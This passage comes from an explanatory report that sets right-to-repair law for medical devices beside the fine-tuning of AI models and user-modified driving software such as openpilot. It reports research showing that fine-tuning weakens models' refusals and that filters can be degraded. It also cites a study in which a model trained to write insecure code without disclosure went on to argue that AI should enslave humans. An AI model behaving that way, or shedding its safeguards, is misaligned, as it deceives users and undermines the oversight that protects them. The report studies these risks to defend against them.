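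A business that remanufactures devices takes on a manufacturer's duties, including registration, injury reports and often FDA clearance. The guidance is for manufacturers and others who service or remanufacture devices, and it doesn't discuss people who modify only their own devices. Applying all those duties to these people would make little sense, for the same reasons as under European law.

### Who may break a digital lock?

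A password may stop an owner from repairing a medical device even with the right part. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the software in a medical device is copyrighted. An owner could therefore break the law by getting past a password to read a fault code, even without copying or selling anything. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

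Since 2021, one exemption has let people bypass locks on medical devices for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. It defines repair much as the FDA does, as restoring the device to its original specifications or to authorized changes in them. The exemption for cars also allows lawful modification. A driver can rely on it to retune an engine within the law, but the medical exemption doesn't protect someone who breaks a lock to install a new dosing program. It also doesn't protect someone who unlocks a higher top speed on a wheelchair, which was the aim of elfy's work on the M25 in Germany.

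The exemptions also don't allow anyone to sell or share tools made for breaking locks, so an owner may have the right to bypass a password but no way to do it. Colorado's law partly solves this problem by requiring the manufacturer to provide a way.

AdvaMed and a trade group for imaging companies sued to overturn the medical exemption, but a federal appeals court in Washington rejected their challenge on September 1, 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that the court held that using copyrighted programs and data to repair medical devices is fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner.

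That decision settled a question about copyright, and a court could reach the same answer even if independent repair were quite dangerous. The FDA's position is more relevant to safety. In 2021, the agency told the Copyright Office that it did not share the view that an exemption limited to repair would necessarily make medical devices less secure.

The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew exemptions and announced on October 28 that the Register would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical-device repair (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). An investment newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), names Philips and AdvaMed as the objectors. The Office will consider the medical-device exemption as a new request, with supporters' evidence due by December 7, 2026 and opponents'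 by February 22, 2027. The court ruling now favors supporters, and the current exemption should last until October 2027 regardless.

In the previous review, the Office refused an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Researchers wanted to test generative models for bias and other harmful output without risking a lawsuit under section 1201. The Register agreed that the research was important but found that many of the obstacles came from companies' control of their own online platforms, not from the ban on breaking locks. For instance, a company can suspend the account of a researcher who gets its chatbot to produce something harmful, and no exemption would require the company to restore it.

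This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A wheelchair owner has the locked program at home, whereas a closed AI model stays with its developer, so a right to break locks gives the model's users very little to work on.

### Does safe repair mean safe modification?

Campaigners sometimes move from a right to repair to a right to modify without much argument. Torrey told Roberts that he could buy parts that would let his van do 120 miles per hour, and asked why he couldn't do the same for a wheelchair that does 4. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but the van's driver needs a license and insurance, and Massachusetts inspects the van every year. Governments can leave car owners fairly free to change their vehicles partly because they have other ways to protect everyone else on the road.

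The injury data support the comparison even less. ECRI deliberately left unauthorized repairs and modifications by patients and other lay users out of its 86 reports. The FDA counted repairs by firms. If it was right that most of the harm people blamed on servicing came from remanufacturing, repair could have a good safety record even if modification had a bad one. The remanufacturing cases don't prove that modification is dangerous either, because nobody knows how many modified devices were in use.

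Repairs are also easier to test than modifications because the manufacturer has already specified how the device should perform. The person who fitted the pump door could measure the flow and compare it with the manufacturer's figure. Someone who makes a wheelchair faster has no manufacturer's figure for whether it will still stop in time on a wet ramp, so they have to decide what counts as safe and design a test for it. Open-source AID users have had to do the same. The evidence that their systems control glucose well comes from trials of those systems, and successful pump repairs could not have provided it.

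Some of what the repair disputes have shown also applies to modification. Manufacturers may be right about a danger, but their word isn't enough to establish it when they also profit from the restriction. People who lack manuals and test procedures make worse changes, whether they are repairing a device or altering it. And a modified device is safer if its owner can restore the original software, which the FDA regards as ordinary servicing. A manufacturer that refuses to supply that software makes it harder for owners to undo a change they regret.

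## What happens to safety when a user fine-tunes an AI model?

Someone who fine-tunes a language model, like someone who makes a wheelchair faster, has to decide for themselves what counts as safe. The model's developer trained it to be helpful but to refuse some requests, such as a request for help poisoning a relative. A user who trains it further to write better clinic letters may weaken those refusals without meaning to or noticing.

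### What training does to the weights

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses its weights to give every possible next token a probability. To fine-tune it, the user collects examples, each with a request and the answer the model should have given. For each token of each answer, the computer calculates

> loss = −log(probability the model gave to that token)

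If the model gave the right token a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3. At 50% the loss is 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. The computer works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the total loss, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch of examples. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

The fine-tuning loss is computed only on the training examples. If none of them contains a dangerous request, the loss won't show that the model has become more willing to answer one.

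Retraining every weight takes a lot of memory, so many users choose low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights are arranged in tables, and a typical table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin tables instead, one with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and the other with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of changes to add to the original. Together, the thin tables contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the original table.

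In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion weights on a single processor in Google's cloud. LoRA produces an adapter, which can be kept in a separate file. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, whereas the wheelchair user whose chair became erratic couldn't undo the problem by unplugging the add-on.

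### Through a provider, or at home

In 2023, OpenAI's customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that the number of epochs was the only training setting customers could choose. OpenAI did the training and kept the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it does the training themselves.

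| | Through a provider's service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the training examples? | The user and the provider | The user, and nobody else if they train on their own computer |
| Who can test the result? | The user and the provider | The user, and anyone they give it to |
| Who can add or remove a filter? | The provider can impose one on every customer | The user |
| Who can withdraw the tuned model? | The provider | Nobody, once other people have copies |

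In a policy brief on this research, Stanford HAI (2024) warns that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. This is true of the training, which can weaken refusals wherever it takes place, but the provider of a closed model can still switch off a tuned version that turns out to be dangerous. Users therefore risk losing a model they have come to depend on.

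Open-weight models, which people can download, are not far behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a somewhat longer delay in cybersecurity, where a misused model could hurt many other people.

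Few individuals have the equipment to fine-tune these models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 14 processors like the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, before any training began. Someone with a single processor has to choose a much smaller model, and most research on the loss of safeguards has also used small models.

### Harmless examples, fewer refusals

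Qi and colleagues tested what happens when a well-meaning user fine-tunes a model on ordinary data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5.

GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst rating on 18 answers (5.5%) before training and 105 (31.8%) afterwards. Llama-2 went from one such answer to 53. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, had a similar effect on both models. The damage was generally greater when the researchers changed the weights in larger steps.

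People can also remove a model's safeguards on purpose, and nobody can reliably stop them once they have the weights.

Researchers don't agree on why harmless examples have this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, so training on thousands of answers that begin helpfully could change what follows. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, which training for a different purpose can overwrite.

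General damage to the model seems a less likely cause. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised by 14.1 percentage points the rate at which an automatic checker flagged Korean answers as unsafe. When the researchers instead changed the weights at random by the same overall amount, they detected no rise.

### Trained on bad code

Some training data changes a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans.

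The work later appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Nature Asia's press summary reports that the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The 20% applies only to those questions, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

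The effect didn't appear when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. So what the model learned must have depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

A well-meaning user might fine-tune a model on bad examples without realizing it. A company's old code may contain many security flaws, and a financial adviser's old emails may contain reckless tips. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. A correction applied while the model was running reduced this to 20.8% at best. The training data was selected for being bad, so these results don't tell us what a few poor examples in a large archive would do.

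Training more cautiously may not help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules on one narrow dataset. None kept the model clearly better behaved while teaching it the task equally well. The researchers found that the original model's internal activity on a test question helped predict how badly the tuned model would answer it. That might eventually show users where to check for bad answers.

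### How much safety do models lose?

The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends heavily on the model and the data. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmless data for one epoch with LoRA. They measured the share of harmful requests each model refused, averaged across seven tests. The table shows how that share changed, in percentage points, for each kind of training data.

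| Model | Refused before training | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 tuned models refused less than before. Training on maths did little damage, but training on code lowered one model's score by 64.5 points and another's by almost nothing. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Still, a user clearly can't assume that their model is safe because another model stayed safe after training on the same data.

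Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, found a less worrying pattern. They trained four models on five harmless datasets, for five epochs instead of one, and asked 1,840 safety questions after each epoch. Safety generally got worse in the first epoch or two and then improved. By the end, the two largest models gave about as many harmful answers as before training, and one of the smaller ones gave fewer. Only the smallest model was worse on average. Studies that stop after one epoch may exaggerate the problem, because users are most likely to keep the version from the last epoch, which usually does the task best.

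Some of the measured harm was also a scoring error. Two of the datasets taught models to reply with a single letter or word, and the models kept doing so when asked dangerous questions. The automatic judge rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that can no longer write a coherent answer may look safe in a test that counts only harmful answers.

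Medical models show how much the training method matters. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. One medical version of that model, UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, while another did so for 4.8%. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese conversations, medical training lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of the larger Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. Choosing a larger model doesn't necessarily protect the user.

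In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical models, including some from the UltraMedical family, with their general-purpose counterparts. They gave each model harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. Their results are less alarming than those of Li and colleagues, possibly because the typical open-weight model in their study already complied with most of the harmful instructions, leaving few refusals for further training to remove.

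### What a pump user can see

People who use a home-built insulin system get a glucose reading every few minutes, which directly measures what could hurt them. When users fine-tune a model, they usually watch its score on the task, which can stay the same or rise even as the model stops refusing harmful requests.

Seth and colleagues trained a small model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusals on one safety test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. In *Lost in Refusal*, a model became better at summarising news, but its rate of flagged answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points, which someone who read only the summaries would not have noticed.

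A general safety test can also miss the loss that matters most. Seth and colleagues trained another model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decisions improved, and its refusals on general safety tests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that tried to get it to discriminate between applicants, its refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of its answers that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The percentages for these prompts would fit a test of just 24. If so, the model lost only two refusals, and the rise in biased answers, from 16 to 23, is stronger evidence of harm. The model was also a poor choice for judging loans before this training.

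Fine-tuning can weaken more than a model's refusals. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that training on code made a model better at Python but increased its bias towards stereotypes, and that medical training improved exam results but lowered scores on a test of truthfulness. Similarly, a hearing aid set slightly too loud can help its wearer hear while gradually damaging their remaining hearing.

Safety limits are also harder to set for an AI model than for an insulin pump. A pump's maximum rate is one number, and the pump can enforce it without information about what the wearer has eaten. No similar number can define harmful text, because the same paragraph about a fatal dose could help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone cause one. Experts and automatic judges can also disagree about whether a particular answer is safe. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*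 (2026), clinicians agreed with the automatic judge 88.8% of the time.

Fixed limits on what a model can access do still work after fine-tuning. If a clinic's model can draft letters but can't send them, fine-tuning won't change that, because another program enforces the restriction. The same is true of a model that can read patient records but not edit them. These limits prevent some serious accidents, but they don't make the letters more accurate.

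The two cases differ most in who gets hurt, since a biased loan model harms the applicants and not the person who tuned it. Copies of a fine-tuned model can also spread. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that people derived from four small ones. Somebody may download one of these, fine-tune it again, and never learn what the first person's training removed. The count includes models that people deliberately made unsafe, and it doesn't show how many of the rest are dangerous.

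Someone who fine-tunes a model to tidy their own notes and doesn't share it is much more like the pump wearer. They may still rely on a bad answer, but other people have less reason to object.

### Why people should be able to do it

Privacy is one reason to fine-tune a downloaded model. A therapist who wants help writing case notes may have no right to send them to an AI company, but with downloaded weights, the notes can stay on the therapist's own computer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a provider checking training data for harmful content has to inspect its customers' data, which may be confidential.

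Another reason to fine-tune a model is language. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. The same report mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but these are real needs that a large company has little reason to meet. Models for smaller languages also need extra care, because those languages usually have fewer safety tests.

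Disabled users have a similar case for fine-tuning. A person whose speech strangers find hard to follow could fine-tune a speech recognizer on recordings of their own voice, and would know better than any developer whether it had understood them. Robert Mandara makes this argument about hearing aids, and it is just as strong for speech recognizers. A bad result would usually be an obvious transcription mistake, which the user could correct.

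Researchers also need access to models. Zhang and colleagues could look for early signs of misalignment because they could examine a model's internal activity before and after training. If only developers could do this, outsiders would have to take their word about what fine-tuning does, as regulators long had to with manufacturers on independent repair.

Users also want to be independent of the provider. A company can raise its prices or retire a model, and the people who depend on it have to adapt. The volunteers who wrote their own software for Alber's wheels worried about this too. An open-weight model keeps working as long as its owner has a computer that can run it.

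None of these reasons requires fine-tuning when clear instructions and a few examples in the prompt would do. Prompting will probably be enough more often as models improve, and it leaves the weights and the safety training unchanged.

### Checks before and after training

A user or provider can inspect the training examples before fine-tuning. This should catch code with known flaws or a reckless email, but removing such examples isn't enough to preserve safety. The Alpaca dataset contained none, and fine-tuning on it still made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

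Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data can limit the loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 of them into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst safety rating on 19.7% of harmful instructions, compared with 31.8% without them. That was still above the original model's 5.5%, and using 1,000 examples didn't help further.

Newer methods choose the training examples or restrict what training can change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes scoring each example for its effect on safety. *SAFE-DRIFT* selects examples that improve the task with less effect on other behaviour. In its medical experiment, this greatly reduced the losses in that behaviour, but the model scored lower on the exam because most of the examples that helped with the task also affected the behaviour the researchers wanted to protect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) limits changes to the parts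 of the model's internal activity linked to refusals. Its tuned models resisted harmful requests about as well as the originals and had competitive task scores.

None of this replaces testing the model after fine-tuning. The simplest test is to give the original and tuned models the same dangerous and harmless requests and compare their answers. The requests should include some that fit the model's job, since the general tests largely missed the problem with the loan model. They should also come from more than one collection. After medical training, one of Seth and colleagues' models refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard test and 22.1% in another.

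By the rule of three, a model that gives no harmful answers to 330 test requests could still give them to almost 1% of similar requests. That rate may be acceptable for a model that only its owner uses, but a public chatbot that receives 100,000 such requests could give about 900 harmful answers.

If the tuned model fails, the user can go back to the original or try to repair it. Seth and colleagues repaired their clinical model in about four seconds by adjusting some of its layers towards a safer reference model. Refusals rose from 57.5% to 72.0%, still short of the original 87.0%, and the exam score didn't fall. A cruder repair at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, so a repair needs as much testing as the fine-tuning did.

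Some repairs also push a model's refusal rate above its original level. One raised the maths-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 77.5% to 96.7%, compared with 80.3% before the maths training. Seth and colleagues caution that a model with a higher rate isn't necessarily safer, because it may simply be refusing too much. They work for Lexsi Labs, which offers commercial licences for the repair software, so independent tests would be welcome.

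### Filters outside the weights

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It is the closest thing a chatbot has to an insulin pump's own dose limit, because fine-tuning the main model leaves the filter unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested several filters on their 1,100 dangerous medical questions and on 1,000 ordinary ones from a medical exam:

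| Filter | Dangerous questions blocked | Ordinary questions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

Suppose a clinic's chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day, 10 of them dangerous. Llama Guard would probably stop all 10, but it would also block about 740 ordinary questions. OpenAI's filter would block only about 20 ordinary questions, but it would let through five or six of the dangerous ones. Staff handling 740 false alarms a day may well turn Llama Guard off.

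Blocking isn't always the safest response, because someone asking about an overdose may need the number of a poison centre. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already handled most of the dangerous questions well, often by explaining the risk or directing the person to a doctor. Putting Llama Guard in front of it cut unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe and useful answers fell from 96.2 to 1.3 because people got a blunt refusal instead.

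The filter also has to stay as its developer tested it. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that the share of attacks that succeeded against WildGuard, a filter model, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. The AAPS rule against modifying the pump makes sense for filters too. A provider can enforce that rule, but someone who runs everything on their own computer can remove the filter, so for them it protects only against accidents.

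### Permissions and expiry dates

AAPS gives new users control in stages, and an organisation could do the same with a tuned model. For the first few weeks, the model might only draft replies, with a person approving each one, as in AAPS's open-loop mode. Staff could then let it send appointment reminders by itself, and later answer simple questions.

Giving a fine-tuned model more freedom in stages would reveal everyday mistakes, but it is a weaker test for a model than for insulin settings. Every dose affects the user's glucose, so a user can learn a lot about the settings from a week of readings. A clinic's model might write thousands of routine letters before anyone asks it for something dangerous. Somebody would have to test it with such requests at each stage, and the model should get more freedom only if it passes. Seth and colleagues' software includes a similar check, releasing a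 tuned model only after it has met set safety thresholds, and keeps earlier versions to return to.

A provider can easily make a tuned model expire by no longer offering it after a set date. A user who has downloaded the weights could set the software to stop loading the adapter after six months unless somebody repeats the safety tests. The software would then run the original model, much as a pump returns to its scheduled rate when commands stop. The original model might do the job less well, but it would refuse the same requests it did before fine-tuning.

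The user can delete that check, as AAPS users can, and copies that other people have downloaded will keep working regardless. Updating also takes more work than installing a new version of an app, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. A user who moves to a newer model has to train and test again, and can't assume the second result will be as safe as the first.

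## What happens to safety when a user modifies a robot or a driving system?

A chatbot's bad answer usually harms someone only after a person acts on it. A modified robot or driving system acts by itself, sometimes at motorway speed, and can hurt people who don't know it has been modified.

The best-documented case is openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, a small company in San Diego. Owners buy a $999 device containing cameras and a computer, fix it to the windscreen and plug it into the car's wiring. The software then keeps the car in its lane. It also controls the speed in some cars, while others still use the manufacturer's cruise control for that. Comma's *Supported Cars* list had 332 entries in July 2026.

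Owners can go further and install a fork, a copy of the code that somebody else has altered. Two identical cars with identical devices may therefore drive differently.

### The letter of 2016

Comma originally planned to sell a finished product, the Comma One. Its founder, George Hotz, was already famous for unlocking the first iPhone. On October 27, 2016, before any device had shipped, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to the company to demand information about the device and warn that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect (Fortune, 2016).

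The demand contained 15 questions, starting with how the device is installed. The deadline was November 10, and the penalty for missing it was $21,000 a day (The Truth About Cars, *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request*, 2016). NHTSA "strongly" encouraged the company to delay until it could ensure that the device was safe, but did not tell Hotz to cancel the product (The Truth About Cars, *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, 2016).

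Hotz cancelled Comma's device the next day, complaining on Twitter that NHTSA had opened with threats and hadn't attempted a dialogue. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argues that NHTSA wanted the same assurances from Comma as from the rest of the industry, and that the two sides mostly misunderstood each other. That seems right about the questions, since a company that wants to steer cars on public roads should be able to explain how it knows its device is safe. But a start-up that had to answer under oath within two weeks could reasonably feel threatened.

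About a month later, Comma published openpilot's code and its early hardware designs, according to Du Yongfang (2026) in the Chinese trade magazine *Auto Business Review*. The company had decided not to sell its product after the letter, but people could now build roughly the same thing themselves, which left NHTSA with no single seller to question. Comma later went back to selling hardware, and the software stayed public.

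### From the camera to the steering

openpilot's driving model is a neural network that learned from recorded drives. It takes in the camera images and predicts where the car should go. Ordinary code turns that prediction into requests to steer, accelerate or brake. The requests then pass through the panda, a part with its own processor that connects the device to the car's internal network. The panda forwards only the requests that its rules allow.

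Comma sets two main requirements on the *Safety* page of its documentation. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react.

The panda enforces the first requirement with a single on/off setting in its memory. Turning on cruise control lets the software's commands through, and cancelling it or touching the brake blocks them. The panda enforces the second requirement by limiting how strongly the software can steer, accelerate or brake.

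These rules still apply if a user swaps the driving model for a worse one. Comma's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Comma invites people to experiment with the model, the interface and the tuning as long as they don't touch the panda's code or the driver monitoring. A home-built insulin system works the same way, because the pump's maximum rate applies whatever the dosing program commands.

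The steering limit shows how much protection this gives. Comma says that at maximum steering the car needs 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration is constant, it follows that

> acceleration = 2 × distance ÷ time² = 2 × 1 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 2.5 metres per second, every second

An American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a typical car about 1.8, so a centred car has a little under a metre to spare on each side. If the model makes the worst steering error that the panda permits, the car reaches the line in about 0.9 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond will be 2.8 metres off course, with most of the car in the next lane. The limit makes a steering error survivable for a driver who is watching with their hands near the wheel, but it protects a driver who is looking at a phone very little.

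The panda's rules are also easier to change than a pump's maximum. A pump wearer who installs AAPS never edits the pump's own software, but the panda's code is public, and a fork can include a different version of it. The car's steering and braking computers add further limits that few owners could edit. Comma tells developers to send only the kinds of command the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so that these limits still apply.

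### When doing nothing is dangerous

The same blog post claims that in a system supervised by a driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is true only if the driver intervenes when needed, because otherwise a vehicle that does nothing would hit a car stopped in the lane ahead.

openpilot is known to be weak here. According to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site that summarised TechCrunch's reporting, Comma itself warns that vehicles standing still in the same lane can affect how well openpilot performs, and that it deliberately limits how hard the software can brake. The limit has a good purpose. If the model mistakes a shadow for a lorry and brakes as hard as it can, the car behind may not stop in time.

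The cost of the limit rises steeply with speed, because

> stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

ISO 15622, the cruise-control standard that Comma says it observes, allows deceleration of up to about 3.5 metres per second squared at motorway speeds. A driver braking hard on a dry road can reach about 8. The table compares these two rates at the speeds reported in two of the crashes described below, assuming that braking starts immediately.

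| Speed | Distance to stop at the cruise-control limit | Distance to stop with hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mph (90 km/h) | 90 metres | 39 metres |
| 82 mph (132 km/h) | 192 metres | 84 metres |

Suppose the system recognises a stationary car 100 metres ahead. At 56 mph, it can stop the car it is driving with 10 metres to spare. At 82 mph, that car would hit the other at about 57 mph, though a driver who braked hard when the system recognised the obstacle would have stopped in time. The car's own emergency braking may help if it is working and detects the obstacle.

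The cap on insulin involves a similar trade-off, but the insulin user has hours to notice low blood sugar and eat something. A driver has much less time to react, because a car at 82 mph covers 100 metres in under three seconds.

A driving system also lacks a fallback as good as the pump's scheduled basal rate. If a car loses its steering assistance on a bend, a human must take over immediately, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes the kind of obstacle that these systems miss.

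### Watching the driver

Openpilot depends on an attentive driver, so it uses a camera in the device to monitor the driver and warns them if they look distracted or drowsy. At the time of the blog post, it also checked for hands on the wheel, and Comma considered either method sufficient by itself.

A warning is useful only if it wakes the driver or the system can do something else when it doesn't. Du points out that what the system can do depends on the car. If openpilot controls the speed, it may be able to slow the car down. If the manufacturer's cruise control sets the speed, openpilot can only keep warning the driver or stop steering, which may make things worse at high speed.

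The monitoring is also less well protected than the brake-pedal rule. It runs in the device's main software, not in the panda, so a user can make the alerts less strict without modifying the panda. Someone is likely to do this, because the alerts interrupt every drive and the danger they guard against almost never appears.

Comma's marketing may encourage that impatience. The company has promised "hands free driving for the car you already have", a 15-minute installation, and software that can drive for hours without intervention, though its small print requires the driver to stay alert throughout. Hours of smooth driving also give a driver much less reason to be careful than new AAPS users get from their week of approving doses, because the driver encounters almost no stopped cars in those hours.

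### What happens to unsafe forks?

Comma prohibits forks from disabling or weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. Developers who change the panda's safety code must keep the full set of automatic safety tests and add tests for whatever they changed, and their code must pass them all. They also lose the right to use the openpilot name. If a fork breaks the rules, Comma bans the fork and its users from Comma's servers.

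Some forks support this policy. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* lists changes that its official versions will not include. For example, its developers won't let the system keep controlling the speed after the driver presses the brake, or resume by itself when the driver releases the pedal. A device that breaks the rules loses access to sunnypilot's channels as well as Comma's.

Other forks continue despite safety objections. In a 2024 copy of their introduction, the developers of Apilot, a Korean fork, wrote that Comma had put it on a list of unsafe forks, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring and various convenience options. They had also modified the panda's code. They warned users that Comma would ban any device that uploaded data, that users were responsible for accidents, and that anyone with doubts should install the official version. The warning is candid,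 but it doesn't reach the other drivers on the road.

A ban is a weak penalty because it cuts the device off from Comma's servers but leaves it able to steer the car. An expired version of AAPS, by contrast, can no longer add insulin to treat high glucose. Bans may even make dangerous forks harder to study, because openpilot uploads some driving data by default and a banned device sends none. Comma therefore probably learns least about the users who have made the riskiest changes.

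Still, the policy must deter some people, particularly those who want the company's online services. The tests also let a developer who wants to change the limits responsibly find out at once if an edit has broken one of them. A volunteer who modifies a wheelchair controller has no comparable tests.

### Five crashes and three deaths

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot and the three latest generations of Comma's devices, about 30,000 in all. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles through companies' crash reports, a consumer complaint and inquiries to police. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and 11 others were injured. NHTSA's first reading of the data was that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded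 to" the vehicles ahead.

Lambert and Du give details of some of the crashes, and ITHome adds what the Louisiana police published:

| Crash | What happened | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, September 2025 | A Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph and caused serious injuries. Honda, citing police and a lawsuit, reported that the driver had set the cruise speed to 80 and fallen asleep. | Whether the driver monitoring was on, and what it did |
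| Louisiana, February 2026 | A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its lights flashing. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. | Whether anything the fork had changed contributed |
| Utah, July 2026 | A Toyota Corolla hit a stationary car at about 56 mph. | Whether openpilot was controlling the speed |

The RAV4 appears to have been running FrogPilot, a third-party fork. That makes the crash the closest parallel to the 2019 insulin overdose, and the same information is missing. Nobody has published which version was running, what its developers or the owner had changed, or what the system detected before the impact. FrogPilot may have introduced a fault, or it may have inherited openpilot's known weakness with stationary vehicles. If the official version would also have hit the police car, the fork's changes did not cause the crash.

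The clearest difference from the insulin case is that the victims hadn't installed the device themselves. The two people who died were passengers, who may have known about it but couldn't reach the brake. The officers attending an earlier accident nearby hadn't agreed to the risk either, and they escaped harm only because their car was empty.

Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) describes the system as powered on or engaged in all five crashes. Lambert is more cautious, writing that NHTSA has confirmed this only for "multiple crashes". Either way, a device can be powered on while the human is driving, so investigators need the logs to establish who or what was controlling the steering, accelerator and brakes.

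The investigation could end without action or lead to a recall. NHTSA's ten newest investigations, opened between October 23 and November 19, don't include a second-stage inquiry into Comma. If the agency finds a defect, Comma can correct the official version, but it can't make the developers of every fork adopt the correction. Even complete control over the software doesn't guarantee a good repair. In November 2025, Waymo finished updating its driverless cars to stop them from passing school buses that were letting children on or off, but most of the incidents that NHTSA had found came after the update.

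### Is openpilot more dangerous than ordinary driving?

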